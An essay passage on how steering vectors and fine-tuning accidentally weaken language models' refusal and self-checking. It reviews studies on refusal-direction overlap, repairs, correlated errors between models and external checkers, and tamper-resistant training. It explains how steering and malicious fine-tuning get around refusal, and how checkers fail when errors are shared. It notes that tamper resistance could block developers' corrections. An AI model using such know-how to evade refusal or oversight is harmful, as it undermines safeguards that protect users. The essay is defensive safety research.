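Researchers have studied accidental damage to refusal more closely than accidental damage to self-checking. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards writing JSON, a format that programs can read. In one model, the share of replies that were valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. The steering also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, even though the steering vectors came from harmless examples. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes a model less likely to begin with a refusal, and that the rest of the reply follows from its first few words.

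In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. On plainly worded harmful requests, steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. On requests worded to get around refusal, the share rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. The effect was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. Openness generally made unsafe answers more common, while a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems made them rarer.

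The overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a better guide. Li and colleagues measured it by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For one kind of request, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Larger models were more sensitive to the overlap. A cosine of −0.1 instead of 0 predicts 3.7 more percentage points of unsafe answers per unit of steering strength in a Llama model with 7 billion weights, and 19.3 more in a Qwen model with 32 billion.

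The obvious repair is to remove the overlap before steering. If v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v − (v·r)r.

For example, if r = (0, 1), the vector (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). This repair reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, and later layers may rebuild the part the researchers removed.

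Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by learning which direction to remove. Their program searched for the direction whose removal best restored refusal of harmful requests, while keeping the steering's effect on ordinary prompts nearly unchanged and not making the model refuse more harmless requests. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, for three traits and seven kinds of request. I calculated the "away" column from the changes they report for each kind.

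| Model | No steering | Away from the trait | Towards the trait | Towards, refusal direction removed | Towards, learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 4.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, and brought the Llama model to within a point of its starting level. It also worked on three kinds of request that the researchers had not used to find the direction. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model, though only about 75% when they steered the 14-billion-weight model towards a trait.

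When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals in one test on the Llama model, refusals of harmless requests rose 13 points above their unsteered level, and when they dropped both limits, refusals rose 50 points above it.

The first three columns also compare equal pushes in opposite directions. In the Qwen models, pushing one way weakened refusal more than pushing the other way strengthened it, but the 14-billion-weight model's rate of unsafe answers could fall by only nine points, and it fell by five. In the Llama model, pushing either way weakened refusal on average. That model already refused nearly everything it should, so almost any disturbance could only make it worse.

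None of these experiments measured self-checking. A vector for a brief or confident style could overlap with the reflection direction in the same way, and a developer could check the angle between them with very little compute. A large overlap would be a reason to test further, but finding little overlap would not prove the vector safe, because removing the overlap with refusal repaired so little.

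Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal too, as the school maths example showed. Hossain and colleagues scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

### The pressure to write less

A provider that charges a flat monthly fee keeps the money it saves by shortening a model's reasoning. Steering can cut reasoning by about a fifth with almost no loss of accuracy on a maths test, so such a provider has an incentive to use it.

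Suppose a provider serves a million answers a day, each with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, at a cost of $2 per million tokens. The reasoning costs $4,000 a day, so cutting it by 22% saves $880. If accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, users receive 1,000 more wrong answers a day, and the provider saves 88 cents for each one. That saving may justify the extra errors in answers about film trivia, but not in answers about drug doses.

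A provider that shortens a model's reasoning sees the saving immediately, while users deal with the errors and may never trace them to the change. A model can lose useful checks this way even though nobody wanted to disable them. Customers who pay for each token have the same reason to shorten the reasoning, but they also bear more of the consequences.

### Do attackers gain?

One argument that the cost difference favors attackers is that an attacker may need only one failure, while a defender has to prevent all of them. Suppose a model makes 20 security mistakes while writing a program and independently catches each with a probability of 95%. At least one mistake survives 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and disabling self-checking raises this to 100%. If the model catches 99% of its mistakes, at least one survives only 18% of the time. An attacker therefore gains more from disabling good self-checking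 than from disabling mediocre self-checking, which often lets a usable mistake through anyway.

Identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one should work on the others. In people, by contrast, the same magnetic stimulation improved some subjects' monitoring and worsened others'. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that even different models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. When a model runs on a provider's servers, uniformity also helps the defender, because one repair reaches every user at once, though it doesn't fix downloaded copies.

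Developers can suppress a model's dangerous habits as easily as attackers can suppress its useful ones. For example, steering individual features returned misaligned models almost to normal. If suppressing a behaviour is generally easier than inducing it, attackers have the advantage in disabling self-checking, and defenders have it in reducing deception or malicious advice.

Repair is also quick once somebody notices the damage, at least for abilities that the original model had. The attacker's gain therefore depends more on how long the loss goes unnoticed than on how easily they can disable self-checking. A provider that tests each new version before release may lose nothing. A company that downloads a modified model and measures only its overall accuracy could use it for years without discovering that the model no longer checks itself.

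### External checkers

A separate checker keeps working when someone steers or damages the model it checks, because the two share no weights or activations. But it may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If one accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the other accepts p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept a share of

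p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With invented error rates, the formula gives:

| Model accepts | Checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The two non-zero correlations come from one of their experiments, in which probes classified claims as true or false from the activations of 15 open-weight models. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. The last row of the table suggests that a more accurate checker can help more than one that is merely different.

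These models judged fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more closely correlated when models judge each other's work. But a checker from a different family can still be useful. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker of the same size from another family separated right answers from wrong ones on a multiple-choice exam as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker helped, presumably because it knew more of the answers.

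Asking one checker several times is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because its errors may not be independent. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) compared a single verdict with a majority vote of five. The error rate stayed the same, but the dependence between verdicts varied. When the errors were independent, voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on right items and accuracy on wrong items) from 66% to 77%. When the verdicts shared a cause in the prompt, voting reached only 71%, and when the errors were deliberately aligned, accuracy fell to 65%.

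Some mistakes that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect the error when both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

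People may make better independent checkers because they learn differently from models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that altered inputs that reliably fool image classifiers affect people much less, and only under severe time pressure. But it acknowledges that separate teams of people make correlated mistakes, partly because some problems are hard for everyone.

Casper and colleagues warn that anyone who holds a model's weights can switch off an external filter. This is a serious weakness when the filter blocks something the user wants. It matters less for self-checking, since a user who wants correct answers has good reason to leave the checker on.

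### Testing after every change

Measuring overall accuracy is an inefficient way to detect lost self-checking. In the earlier example, a model scores 92% with reflection and 90% without it. A tester would need about 3,200 problems for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model also corrected a fifth of planted errors before the change and none afterwards, about 35 problems with planted errors would be enough.

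A targeted test can be nearly a hundred times smaller, so a developer could run it after every round of fine-tuning, compression or steering. Hossain and colleagues say that safety tests currently often cover only the original model.

Like a fair test of steering, this test should also include the model's own mistakes and answers it got right. Companies that download a modified model can run it without having to trust whoever modified the model.

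### Training models to resist tampering

If a developer releases the weights, tests can reveal damage to later copies but can't prevent it. Several groups have therefore tried to train safeguards that survive further training. The best-known success is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 updates of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

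A developer can keep a model from gaining an unwanted ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. An attacker then has to build the ability, which takes much more work than switching on one the model already has. This defence can't protect self-checking, because the developer wants the model to keep that ability and the attacker wants to disable it.

Researchers also dispute how strong the defence is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the measured resistance is an artefact of how the weights represent the model, not a result of the missing knowledge.

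Methods applied after the initial training have done worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best ones withstand at most several hundred updates of hostile training. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. In every model, at least one form of tampering raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 while largely preserving the model's other abilities. One defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any tampering the defended model scored only 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one.

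The results were better when tampering was limited to 64 updates and only 2% of the data was harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence for this case, and it reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Accidental damage probably resembles this weaker tampering more than a determined attack. Sheikh's drilled copy lost much of its maths ability in 20 updates, so even a defence that held for a few hundred updates could prevent many accidents. However, these experiments protected refusal, and someone would have to show that the same methods can protect self-checking.

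McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model that recovers from steering cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering. Strengthening its resistance to steering might protect it from an attacker, but could also block a developer trying to steer it back towards checking its work.
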